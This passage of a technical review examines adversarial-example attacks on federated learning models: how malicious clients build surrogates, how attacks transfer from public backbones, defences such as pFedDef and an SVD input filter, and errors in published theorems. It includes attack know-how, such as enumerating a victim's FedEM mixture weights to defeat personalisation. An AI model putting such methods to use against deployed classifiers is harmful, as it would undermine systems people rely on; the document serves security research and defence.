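In smaller federations, each member holds a larger share of the data. One malicious client out of ten achieved more than 60%, and two achieved 90%. With 30 clients, three malicious ones achieved over 70% and five achieved 90%. This suggests that the attacker's share of the training data matters more than the number of malicious clients. A federation of ten hospitals would therefore be at risk from a single member, which may hold a tenth of the data or more.

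The plain surrogate's transfer rate fell as its data grew from 20 clients to 100. Li and colleagues suggest that more data helps at first because a surrogate with little data is too inaccurate to resemble the target. Once the surrogate is accurate enough, in their view, its main remaining difference from the target is that it was trained centrally rather than by federated learning. To test this, they divided the pooled images among simulated clients and trained a surrogate by federated learning. That surrogate's transfer rate kept rising with the amount of data, to 99%.

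The attacker can run this simulation on one computer and does not need to reproduce the real division of the data. When Li and colleagues trained the surrogate and the target on two different random divisions, they found no significant difference in transfer (p = 0.393). They repeated the experiment only four times, so they could have missed a small difference.

### What an attacker gains by joining

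Malicious clients have the same images whether or not they join the federation, so joining helps them only because the target then trains on those images. Li and colleagues regard this overlap in training data as crucial. Attacks made with a surrogate trained on different images from the same distribution transferred less well than attacks made with one trained on the clients' own images. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in a hundred other classes, was ineffective.

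Training on the same data as the target makes a surrogate better, but outsiders with good data of their own are still a threat. Demontis and colleagues trained their targets on 5,900 handwritten eights and nines and their surrogates on a separate 5,900, and never queried the targets. Adversarial examples still transferred between the models.

An attacker with no labelled data can instead send images to the target and train a surrogate on its outputs. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this surrogate did slightly better than a plain one trained on pooled data and consistently worse than one trained by federated learning. The attacker needed 500 queries to collect as much data as one client holds.

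An old copy of the global model is a much better surrogate than a model trained on a few clients' data. In an appendix, Li and colleagues attack a model that they stopped after about 75 epochs, using copies saved at epochs 20, 40 and 60. The transfer rates were 89.98%, 91.45% and 94.66%, so even a copy from about a quarter of the way through training did better than a plain surrogate trained on 30 clients' data. This suggests that a former client's copy stays useful for a long time within one training run. The results call for some caution, because the table's "white-box" rate of 91.48% is identical to the paper's rate for transfer between two centralised models, whereas an attack on the target itself would have a transfer rate of 100% by definition. The appendix also does not show whether an old copy remains useful after the operator retrains the model from scratch.

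### Are federated models harder to fool?

Li and colleagues conclude, partly from white-box attacks, that a federated model is more robust than a centralised one of equal accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. The middle columns compare models that they stopped training early, at roughly the same accuracy, and the last two columns show fully trained models. For ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs in 200 classes, they used the smaller limit r = 2/255.

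| Model | Centralised, stopped early | Federated, stopped early | Centralised, full training | Federated, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.01% (90.20%) | 0.05% (90.29%) | 0.40% (95.24%) | 0.02% (92.31%) |
| Same, adversarial training | 23.27% (81.23%) | 36.44% (80.05%) | 46.09% (89.46%) | 39.11% (81.05%) |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1.24% (75.06%) | 3.68% (75.09%) | 0.35% (82.41%) | 3.98% (76.83%) |
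| Same, adversarial training | 20.89% (73.15%) | 25.5% (72.85%) | 28.92% (76.78%) | 24.35% (72.87%) |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50 | 3.68% (55.05%) | 13.42% (55.03%) | 8.41% (65.79%) | 15.68% (60.59%) |
| Same, adversarial training | 31.20% (50.04%) | 38.31% (50.18%) | 32.84% (55.59%) | 41.13% (54.92%) |

At matched accuracy, the federated model is more robust in all six rows. The difference in the first row, 0.01% versus 0.05%, means very little because it is four of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and both models are defenceless there. The gap on ImageNet200 is larger, at almost ten percentage points without adversarial training.

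Matching the accuracies requires early stopping, which puts the centralised model at a disadvantage. For the adversarially trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues stopped the centralised version at 81% accuracy and 23% robust accuracy, although further training would have raised these to 89% and 46%. The federated version was already close to its final results. When both versions are fully trained, the centralised one is more accurate and more robust. Across all six rows, each approach does better in three after full training, and the federated model keeps its lead in both ImageNet200 rows.

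The centralised and federated models also differed in training settings that are unrelated to federation but can affect robustness. Li and colleagues trained the centralised models with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and a learning rate of 0.01, while they trained the federated models without momentum and with a learning rate of 0.1. Ten steps of PGD without a restart is also a fairly weak attack, so the 13.42% might fall under a stronger one, particularly if the model's gradients are misleading. The ImageNet200 results are a reason to investigate further, but they do not establish that federation itself makes a model robust.

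The next table shows the transfer rate for each pair of surrogate and target models. Both models were trained on the full dataset and stopped at matched accuracy.

| Model | Federated target, federated surrogate | Federated target, centralised surrogate | Centralised target, federated surrogate | Centralised target, centralised surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 99.83% | 71.94% | 97.67% | 91.48% |
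| CIFAR-10, small network | 76.32% | 56.59% | 71.84% | 68.19% |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50 | 95.60% | 54.00% | 86.74% | 83.13% |

If the attacker uses the better surrogate for each target, the federated target is easier to fool than the centralised one in all three rows. The federated target looks more robust only when the attacker uses a centralised surrogate. For the ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, attacks from a centralised surrogate transfer to the federated target at a rate of 71.94%, compared with 91.48% for the centralised target, but a federated surrogate raises the rate on the federated target to 99.83%.

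The same difficulty arises outside federated learning. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) concludes that a low success rate may reflect an incompatible pair of models, and is not by itself evidence that the target is robust. Li and colleagues largely measured how different a federated model is from a centralised one.

### The theorem about transfer

Li and colleagues also support their claim with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the expected cosine between the gradients of a centralised surrogate and the target. The bound is smaller for a federated target than for a centralised one, but this doesn't mean that the cosine itself is smaller. If the cosine is at least 0.3 for the federated target and at least 0.5 for the centralised one, the actual values could be 0.9 and 0.6.

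The proof has a more basic problem. It treats a simple quadratic model with parameters θ′ after federated training and θ* at the centralised optimum, where X is the matrix of training inputs. One step asserts that

(θ′ − θ*)ᵀXᵀX(θ′ − θ*) ≥ ‖θ′‖ ‖θ*‖.

When θ′ equals θ*, the left side is zero and the right side is positive, unless the parameters are all zero. Because of this mistake, the final bound grows without limit as the number of training steps increases, and eventually exceeds 1, which is impossible for a cosine. The evidence for robustness therefore comes only from the experiments.

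### More clients, uneven data and more averaging

Li and colleagues then varied the federation and attacked each version with a centralised surrogate. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with the transfer rate. These run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the transfer rate fell as the quantity in the first column rose.

| What they increased | ResNet50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
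| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| Most classes a client may hold, 10 clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Most classes a client may hold, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of the clients' mixes of classes | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Differences in the size of clients' datasets | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| Clients averaged per round, surrogate trained on all the data | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| Clients averaged per round, surrogate trained on 30 clients' data | −0.71 | −0.77 |

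Transfer fell when the data was split among more clients, when each client held fewer classes, and when the server averaged more clients per round. The effect of averaging also appeared with three other aggregation methods, including Krum. The evidence on uneven data is less consistent. For the small network, two of the four measures of unevenness did not correlate significantly with transfer, and for the ResNet50 the correlation of −0.44 is borderline (p = 0.05). Rank correlations also measure only the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size, so a value of −0.83 could accompany a small drop in the transfer rate.

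Li and colleagues trained the surrogates in all these tests centrally. Dividing the data among more clients, or giving each client fewer classes, makes federated training less like centralised training, so a centralised surrogate is unsurprisingly a poorer guide to the federated model. Li and colleagues recognise that attackers can do better by training the surrogate more like the target. They advise defenders to average more clients per round, but did not test whether this still helps against a surrogate trained in the same way as the target.

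Their theoretical argument for averaging is also inconclusive. They show that averaging the predictions of n independently trained models reduces the error from variation between models to 1/n of its size. FedAvg averages parameters instead, and its clients are not independent because they start each round from the same model. Their theorem about the cosine even suggests the opposite, since its lower bound rises with the number of clients averaged.

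Uneven data offers little protection against a client who attacks with a model from the federation. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used a client's local model to attack undefended models and reduced their accuracy to below 1%, whether the data was even or uneven.

### When everyone starts from the same public model

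Li and colleagues trained their federated models from random parameters. According to *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which accompanied a tutorial at a federated learning summer school, tutorials and benchmark studies often start this way, but development projects typically start from a backbone, a large network already trained on public data. Developers adapt it centrally to the task with whatever representative data they have, and use federated learning only to refine it on data they cannot collect. Clients may then train only a small part of the network, such as the final classification layer.

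An attacker who has the same public backbone can attack its features, the list of numbers that it computes from an image and passes to the later layers. The attacker uses PGD to alter the image so that its features differ as much as possible from those of the original. This requires neither the final layers nor any of the clients' data. Any later layers then receive the corrupted features as input.

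Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested how well this works after a developer has adapted the backbone. They fine-tuned each of three public models in two ways: with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, and with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They crafted the attacks on the public versions and measured the accuracy of the adapted ones.

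| Public model | Backbone unchanged | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning gave a great deal of protection, while LoRA gave almost none. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the classifier's output instead of the features, the LoRA versions did even worse, scoring 5% to 6%, while the fully fine-tuned ones scored between 75.7% and 92.0%.

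*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) is a broader study of 352 models built from 21 public backbones, with about 20,000 pairings of surrogate and target. Each surrogate started from the same backbone as its target but could differ in training data, number of added layers, and whether training changed all the weights or only those in the added layers. Not knowing which weights the developer had trained weakened the attack most, followed by not knowing the dataset. The surrogates were nearly as effective as a white-box attack when the developer had trained only the added layers, but much less effective when the developer had retrained all the weights.

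On average, attacking the backbone's features alone worked at least as well as using a surrogate trained with the target's full recipe but with different final weights. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the backbone attack beat a strong black-box attack. However, they allowed the black-box attack only ten queries per image, and they note that such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000, so this comparison is less informative than the one with a white-box attack.

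The two studies had different results for full fine-tuning. Arakelyan and colleagues found that the attack on features was highly effective no matter how the developer had tuned the target, while Pulfer and colleagues found that it mostly failed once all the weights had changed. The studies used different backbones and datasets, and Pulfer and colleagues kept the typical change to a pixel at about 1% of the brightness range, which may have made their attacks weaker. A developer can't yet rely on full fine-tuning as a defence.

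Both groups fine-tuned their models centrally. This matters little for a federation that keeps the backbone fixed, because the fixed layers are identical however the clients train the rest, so the weakness that Pulfer and colleagues found in unchanged backbones should also appear there. If the clients retrain all the weights, the outcome is harder to predict, because it depends on how far many rounds of averaging move the model from its public starting point. Li and colleagues' pretraining experiment does not settle this, because only the surrogate started from public weights.

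Federated prompt tuning uses a fixed public backbone. Clients take CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, and train only a small set of additional inputs called prompts. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *FedAPT* that the resulting models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that research on the method has mostly ignored this. An attacker who lacks the prompts still has nearly all of the model. Pulfer and colleagues attacked CLIP's image features without using text and reduced its accuracy on a set of ImageNet photographs from 55.95% to 0.03%. They did not test federated prompts, which could change the result somewhat, but prompts that affect only the text side would not change the image features.

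*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes similar attacks on private models that classify recordings of brain activity rather than photographs. An attacker can craft these attacks using only the public encoder that the models are built on, without querying the target. Many developers may build on the same encoder, so a single weakness in it can affect all of their systems, even if they have never shared data. One possible remedy is to build on an encoder trained to resist adversarial examples. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* recommends testing whether this reduces transfer to the models built on the encoder.

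## Attacks between clients whose models differ

Li and colleagues attacked a single global model that every client shares. In personalised federated learning, each client has its own variant, fitted to its own data. A client trying to fool another therefore has a model related to the victim's but not identical to it, and the difference might make some attacks fail. In experiments so far, this difference has protected clients very little by itself, but it helps more when combined with adversarial training.

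### Insiders and outsiders

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Singh et al., 2023) calls an evasion attack internal when one member of a federation uses its own trained model to craft inputs that fool another member's model. For example, a spammer could join a federation that trains spam filters, write messages that get past their own filter, and send them to the other members. An external attacker has none of the clients' models.

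How much an insider knows about the victim's model depends on how the clients train. Under FedAvg all clients have the same model, so the insider has white-box access. Personalised training gives the insider grey-box access. If each client trains alone and shares nothing, the insider's model is only a surrogate and the attack is black-box.

Kim and colleagues compared these three cases by dividing CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients, each training MobileNetV2, a small image network. Their personalised method was FedEM, explained below. The attacker used ten steps of PGD and could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to r = 4.5.

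| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under internal attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93% | 0% |
| Local training only | 38% | 33% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% |

They interpret these results as a trade-off. Clients that share more during training get more accurate models, but the models also become more alike, so attacks transfer better between them. However, being an insider gave an attacker little advantage against an undefended FedAvg model, because external attacks also reduced its accuracy to 2%.

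The 2023 paper argues that personalisation can escape this trade-off. An earlier version, *pFedDef* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), had better evidence for that on CIFAR-10, where FedEM was slightly more accurate than FedAvg on unaltered images, at 84% against 81%. In the 2023 results, FedEM has 13% accuracy under attack but is 17 percentage points less accurate than FedAvg on unaltered images.

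### Models with little accuracy to lose

The locally trained models lost only five percentage points under attack, but they were already wrong on 62% of ordinary images. Low accuracy can make a model look robust. Suppose half of a client's images show cats, and its model labels every image "cat". The model is right half the time, and no attack can reduce its accuracy because its output never changes. A network trained on a few images from a few classes may behave partly like this.

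Li and colleagues' transfer rate avoids this problem by counting only images that both models classify correctly before the attack. Kim and colleagues instead report accuracy over all the attacked images. In the 2022 version, these images came from the attacker's test data, which adds a bias in the other direction. A victim's model trained on different data may misclassify some of these images even when they are unaltered, and those errors then count as successes for the attack.

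Local training also protected clients much less on other datasets. With CIFAR-100 divided among 50 clients, the local models' accuracy fell from 29% to 4% under internal attack, almost as low as FedEM's 3% and FedAvg's 1%. The 2022 version also included a test on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, where the model had to assign each user to one of five groups. The local models' accuracy fell from 59% to 12%, and FedEM's from 64% to 10%. Models that clients train entirely separately can therefore still share most of their weaknesses, as the earlier work on transfer suggested.

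### How pFedDef works

Kim and colleagues propose a defence, pFedDef, that adds adversarial training to FedEM. FedEM assumes that every client's data is a mixture drawn from a few underlying sources, three in these experiments. The federation trains one component model fⱼ for each source, and client k predicts with its own weighted combination of them:

hₖ(x) = Σⱼ πₖⱼ fⱼ(x),

where the weights πₖⱼ add up to 1. Nobody knows the sources or the weights in advance. Each client estimates how likely each of its examples is to have come from each source, then uses these estimates to update its weights and the component models. The server averages the clients' versions of each component and sends the results back. Two clients with weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) thus make different predictions from the same three components.

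In pFedDef, clients also train on adversarial examples. Generating these takes a lot of computation, so the method shifts some of the work from weak devices to stronger ones:

1. The federation sets a target G for the share of training examples that should be adversarial, usually 0.5. Each client reports Rₖ, the largest share it can afford to generate.
2. Each client's own share, aₖ, starts at G, or at Rₖ if that is lower.
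3. Clients with spare capacity, taken in random order, raise their shares in small steps as long as this brings the federation closer to its target for each component.
4. At regular intervals, each client runs PGD against its own current model to alter a share aₖ of its examples.
5. Between these updates, the clients run FedEM on the mixture of altered and unaltered examples.

In step 3, the aim is in effect to minimise

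Σⱼ |Σₖ (aₖ − G) nₖ πₖⱼ|,

where nₖ is the number of examples client k holds. For example, suppose two clients have 100 images each and the same weights, and the target is 0.5. An old phone can alter 20% of its images and a newer one can alter 90%. They start with 20 and 50 adversarial images, 30 short of the 100 that the federation wants, so the newer phone raises its share to 80%. If the newer phone's images came from a completely different source, extra adversarial examples there would not make up the shortfall in the old phone's component, and the method would leave its share at 50%. A weak device therefore gets help only from clients with similar data.

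This sharing raised robustness most when few clients could generate adversarial examples. The main settings also seem to use more computation than necessary, since making more than 30% of the examples adversarial or using more than five PGD steps brought little further improvement.

### What pFedDef gains and what it costs

The next table compares pFedDef with federated adversarial training, in which clients run FedAvg on both ordinary and adversarial examples, and with local adversarial training, in which each client trains on both kinds by itself. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the model sorts into 16 classes by whether the person is smiling, is male, wears glasses, and wears a hat. It is divided among clients more realistically than CIFAR-10, which is split artificially. For Fake News, a language model converts each article into a list of numbers, which a small network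 then classifies. An attacker who finds a harmful change to those numbers would still need to find wording that produces it.

| Dataset and method | Unaltered inputs | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, federated adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, local adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| CelebA, federated adversarial training | 78% | 18% | 69% |
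| CelebA, local adversarial training | 58% | 35% | 37% |
| CelebA, pFedDef | 78% | 35% | 61% |
| Fake News, federated adversarial training | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| Fake News, local adversarial training | 79% | 48% | 40% |
| Fake News, pFedDef | 79% | 52% | 53% |

Adversarial training greatly increases the advantage of being an insider. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained FedAvg model resisted most external attacks but had only 30% accuracy against an attacker who held the same model. On Fake News, the external attack did not lower that model's average accuracy, while the internal attack reduced it to zero. A federation that tested only against outsiders would therefore greatly overestimate its model's robustness.

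The abstract of the 2023 paper states that personalisation with adversarial training increases "relative internal attack robustness" by 60%. On CIFAR-10, this means that accuracy under internal attack rose from 30% to 48%, or 18 percentage points. Relative gains can look more impressive when the starting accuracy is low. On CIFAR-100, pFedDef raised accuracy under internal attack from 7% to 16%, a relative gain of about 129%, but the model still misclassified 84% of attacked images.

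On CIFAR-10, pFedDef also lowered accuracy compared with federated adversarial training, by 14 percentage points on unaltered images and by 15 under external attack. If a share p of the inputs comes from an insider attack and the rest are unaltered, pFedDef classifies 66 − 18p percent of them correctly and federated adversarial training 80 − 50p percent. pFedDef gives more correct answers only when p exceeds about 0.44. An operator might still prefer it if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. The case for pFedDef is stronger on the other two datasets, where it was at least as accurate on unaltered inputs.

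Results also varied widely between clients. On Fake News, the standard deviation across clients was 32 percentage points for both pFedDef and local adversarial training under internal attack, so the difference between their averages, 52% and 48%, is weak evidence that one is better than the other. An operator should check the least protected clients as well as the average.

To explain why transfer falls, Kim and colleagues measured how far an input must move in a given direction before a client's model changes its answer, and compared this distance between pairs of clients. In the directions an attacker would use, the distances for pFedDef models differed by 32.7 on average, nearly as much as for models from local adversarial training, at 33.3. In the directions of ordinary images from other classes, the differences were 8.8 and 26.6. The distances for pFedDef models were thus fairly similar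 in the directions of ordinary images but much less similar in adversarial directions. Their gradients were also less aligned than those of FedEM models. Some of the increase in the difference may occur because adversarial training lengthens both distances. If it doubled distances of 5 and 10 to 10 and 20, the difference would double too, although the ratio between them would stay the same.

Simpler personalisation may work nearly as well as pFedDef. When clients continued training on their own data after federated adversarial training, their models diverged and became about as robust against insiders as pFedDef models. Too much extra training made them overfit and lose accuracy. pFedDef's advantage doesn't come only from uneven data, because its robustness increased when data was divided more evenly among clients, while FedEM's decreased.

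### Colluding clients

Several insiders can combine their knowledge. Kim and colleagues tested this with up to three attackers, each with data from a different underlying source. Each attacker computed a change to the same image, and they submitted the average of the changes. Adding attackers made the attack more successful against FedEM but made little difference against pFedDef. Kim and colleagues conclude that pFedDef also holds if an insider tries other combinations of weights.

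Averaging is a fairly weak test of that conclusion, since changes that point in opposite directions cancel out. FedEM's server sends every component model to every client, so an insider needs only the victim's mixture weights to reproduce the victim's model. There are three weights and they add up to 1, so the insider could try every combination in steps of 0.1 with only 66 candidates, one of which would be close to the victim's weights. The insider could run PGD directly against each candidate, or against all of them at once. Personalisation by mixture therefore hides very little from a determined insider, and the 48% on CIFAR-10 could fall under such an attack.

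### A bound based on clients' labels

Xiong and colleagues looked for a general relationship between how much two clients' data differs and how well attacks transfer between them. They studied FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ − θₜ‖² to each client's loss. The penalty keeps the client's parameters θ close to θₜ, the global model received at the start of the round.

Their argument compares an attacker A and a victim V during one round. Let pₖ(c) be the share of client k's examples that have label c, and G𝒸(θ) the average gradient of the loss, with respect to the parameters, over examples with that label. With a step size of η, each local step changes client k's parameters as follows:

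θₖ ← θₖ − η[Σ𝒸 pₖ(c) G𝒸(θₖ) + μ(θₖ − θₜ)].

The two clients' parameters move apart for two reasons. Their label shares differ, so they weight the class gradients differently, and once their parameters differ, the gradients themselves differ as well. Let G be the largest class gradient, let γ limit how quickly gradients change with the parameters, and define

D = Σ𝒸 |p_V(c) − p_A(c)|, b = 1 − ημ + ηγ.

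Each step then multiplies the existing distance between the parameters by at most b and adds at most ηDG. The clients start the round with identical parameters, so after m steps the distance is at most ηDG(1 + b + … + bᵐ⁻¹). If the loss changes by at most ι for each unit of distance between parameters, then for any adversarial example x′

|L(θ_A, x′, y) − L(θ_V, x′, y)| ≤ ιηDG(1 + b + … + bᵐ⁻¹).

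Clients with similar label shares thus have similar losses on x′, and an input that fools one should usually fool the other.

This form of the theorem corrects two mistakes in the published one. The published theorem takes the absolute value after summing the differences over labels, which always gives zero because each client's shares add up to 1. For example, if the attacker's shares of two labels are (0.9, 0.1) and the victim's are (0.1, 0.9), the differences are −0.8 and 0.8, which sum to zero, whereas D is 1.6. In the last line of the derivation, the operation between the label term and the sum of powers of b also changes from multiplication to addition. With both mistakes, the bound doesn't depend on the labels. Correcting only the second would make the bound zero, which would imply that any two clients always have the same loss. Xiong and colleagues use the sum of absolute differences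 in their experiments, so they probably intended the corrected form.

Even in that form, the bound is often too loose to be useful. If γ exceeds μ, then b is greater than 1 and the sum grows exponentially with the number of local steps. With η = 0.01, the step size in the paper's experiments, and γ − μ = 10, b is 1.1. The sum is then about 16 after 10 steps and about 138,000 after 100, the number of steps a client takes in one pass through 5,000 images in batches of 50.

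The argument also assumes that images with the same label look alike across clients, which is doubtful for hospitals with different scanners. It gives only an upper limit on the difference in loss, so it cannot show that an attack will fail when labels differ. The difference in loss is also an imperfect measure of transfer. If x′ gives the attacker's model a loss of 2 and the victim's a loss of 6, the difference is large even though x′ fools the victim's model more.

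### Why uneven data protected so little

Xiong and colleagues tested the relationship on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients. The gap between the attacker's and the victim's loss tended to widen as the two clients' label shares diverged, with rank correlations of a little over 0.4 and 0.5. Attacks succeeded much less often as the distance between the two models' parameters grew. The second result matters for former clients, whom Xiong and colleagues count as possible attackers, because an old copy of the model moves further from the current one as training continues.

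Yet undefended models still fell below 1% accuracy with uneven data. The table compares the results on uneven CIFAR-10 data with those of Kim and colleagues for FedEM.

| | Kim and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 40 | 10 or 100 |
| How clients' models differ | Each has its own weights for three shared components | Each trains the shared model for three passes over its own data |
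| Network | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 or WideResNet-28-10 |
| Attack | PGD, 10 steps | Four methods, 100 steps each |
| Perturbation limit | Euclidean length of 4.5 | 8/255 for each pixel value |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 76% | 87% or 76% |
| Accuracy under attack | 13% | Below 1% |

The results are closer than they first appear, because FedEM also lost most of its accuracy. Local training on CIFAR-10 gave the clearest protection in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but Xiong and colleagues did not test it.

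The remaining difference most likely arises because FedProx clients' models are barely personalized. They start each round from the same parameters, and the penalty keeps them close to those parameters. Uneven data may change what a model predicts for rare classes without changing most of the weaknesses it inherits from the global model. A stronger penalty makes training on uneven data more stable, but it also reduces b in the bound above, so it may help an attacker.

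The number of attack steps probably contributes too. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy under internal attack fell for both FedAvg and FedEM as the attacker took more steps, and Xiong and colleagues allowed ten times as many. Three of their four methods also include techniques designed to improve transfer, such as randomly resizing the image at each step. These can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth, a basic repeated FGSM, was just as effective.

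The studies' limits on how much the attacker could change an image are harder to compare. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. If both groups used pixel values from 0 to 1, Kim and colleagues allowed a change more than twice as long, so the limit can't explain why their attack did less damage. If Kim and colleagues first divided the values by their standard deviation, as is common for image networks, their limit of 4.5 would correspond to only about 0.9 on the original scale. The studies may also differ in how unevenly they divided the data among clients. Xiong and colleagues used three levels of unevenness but did not specify which one their accuracy tables reflect. Running the same attack on FedEM and FedProx models trained on the same division of data would distinguish between these explanations.

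### Filtering the input

Xiong and colleagues' own defence combines adversarial training with a filter on the input. The filter uses the singular value decomposition, which writes an image x as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. In matrix form x = UΣVᵀ, where the singular values lie on the diagonal of Σ. The client multiplies each of them by a learned factor from a mask M and rebuilds the image as

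x̂ = U(Σ ⊙ M)Vᵀ.

For example, factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 would turn singular values of 10, 3 and 0.5 into 10, 2.7 and 0.05, almost removing the weakest pattern. The aim is to suppress patterns an attacker can exploit and keep those that identify the object. Each client learns the mask together with the model, giving equal weight to ordinary and adversarial examples.

The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

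| Data and network | Federated adversarial training | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even, VGG11 | 78.0% (93.5%) | 79.9% (92.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, even, WideResNet | 78.2% (86.0%) | 82.5% (86.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, VGG11 | 45.1% (86.1%) | 49.9% (83.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, uneven, WideResNet | 45.7% (74.5%) | 54.1% (77.5%) |
| SVHN, even, VGG11 | 42.9% (95.7%) | 45.6% (95.7%) |
| SVHN, even, WideResNet | 54.9% (95.7%) | 56.5% (95.5%) |
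| SVHN, uneven, VGG11 | 27.4% (93.6%) | 28.5% (94.1%) |
| SVHN, uneven, WideResNet | 23.2% (90.8%) | 25.0% (92.0%) |

The filter helped by 1 to 8 percentage points in every row, but most of the protection came from adversarial training. Uneven data made the defended models much less robust, even though the theory suggests it should make attacks transfer less well. Any protection from the differences between clients was evidently smaller than the harm that uneven data did to adversarial training.

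The figures for CIFAR-10 with evenly divided data are surprisingly high. At the same limit of 8/255, Li and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet50 models scored at most 46% against an attacker who had the model. Xiong and colleagues' centralised VGG11, included as an upper bound, scored at least 93% under attack and 96% without one. The attacks barely affected it, so the attacker probably did not have a close copy of the defended model. In that respect the results are closer to Kim and colleagues' external test, where federated adversarial training scored 77%, than to their internal test, where it scored 30%. A client that attacks using its own adversarially trained model, including the filter, might do considerably more damage.

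Only the experiments show that the filter works; the theory does not support it. Xiong and colleagues argue that the filter reduces G, the largest gradient in their bound. But a smaller G would bring the two clients' losses closer together, which by their own definition means better transfer.

### Personalising part of the model

In many personalised methods, clients share most of the network and keep only their final layers private. *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Fan and Chen, 2026) found that the most common personalised methods are more vulnerable than centralised learning to attacks from fellow clients. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because the two studies use different baselines. Personalisation gives an insider less information than FedAvg does, but more than centralised learning, where no participant receives the model.

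Experiments with backdoors show how a shared layer can carry a weakness from one client to another. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) trained four clients to predict engine wear with FedRep, a method in which clients share an encoder and keep the final layers private. One client poisoned its training data so that a certain sensor reading, the trigger, would make a faulty engine look healthy. On average, the trigger worked on the honest clients' models 63% of the time and on the attacker's own model 62% of the time. The private layers did not protect the honest clients because they took their input from the poisoned encoder. An evasion attacker can also target the shared layers, as in the attacks on public backbones described earlier.

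Another approach is to make the shared layers robust instead of relying on the private ones to differ. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model and has clients adversarially train a small shared adapter, a variant of LoRA, along with a private classifier. In preliminary tests with uneven data, keeping the classifier private gave better average accuracy than sharing it, both with and without an attack. Training an adapter also suits weak devices. For one medium-sized vision transformer, it reduced the trainable parameters from 85 million to about 1 million and needed a third of the memory. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.1%, compared with 59.0% when all the weights were trainable. The smaller ResNet18 did worse with the adapter, at 46.7% compared with 54.4%.

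Qi and colleagues consider a grey-box attacker who has only the public model, and a white-box attacker who has all of the victim's parameters. A fellow client falls between the two because it has the public model and the shared adapter, and lacks only the victim's classifier. White-box accuracy is therefore the safer measure of how well such a system would withstand an attack by another client.

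## Why privacy for training data does not promise stable predictions

Some operators already train their models under differential privacy, so it would be convenient if the same guarantee also protected those models against evasion. The way researchers describe differential privacy encourages this hope. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, for example, write in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that it "defines privacy in terms of robustness". The tempting argument goes like this:

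1. Under differential privacy, one data point has little influence on the result.
2. An adversarial example is a small change to one data point.
3. Therefore a differentially private model resists adversarial examples.

"Data point" has two meanings in this argument. In the definition of differential privacy, it means a training record, and the result is the trained model. In an evasion attack, it means an input that someone submits after training, and the result is the model's prediction for that input.

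### Training records and test inputs

Let M(d) be the model that a private procedure trains on dataset d, and h(M(d), x) its prediction for input x. Anything that depends on the data only through a private model inherits the model's guarantee. For any fixed input x, any label y and any neighbouring dataset d′, it follows that

Pr[h(M(d), x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[h(M(d′), x) = y] + δ.

Privacy therefore makes predictions stable when one training record changes. A defence against evasion must keep them stable when the dataset stays the same and the input changes, which means comparing Pr[h(M(d), x) = y] with Pr[h(M(d), x′) = y]. The definition of differential privacy places no condition on how much a model's predictions may differ between two similar inputs.

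For example, suppose a training procedure ignores its data and always returns the earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5. Its output is the same for every dataset, so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest privacy possible. An attacker with r = 0.2 can still flip the label by changing (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.2), so even ε = 0 does not guarantee robustness, and neither does any larger ε.

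Public backbones are a realistic version of this example. If a federation keeps the backbone's layers fixed, its private data does not affect them, so they use none of the privacy budget. But Pulfer and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0.2% by attacking the features of its fixed backbone.

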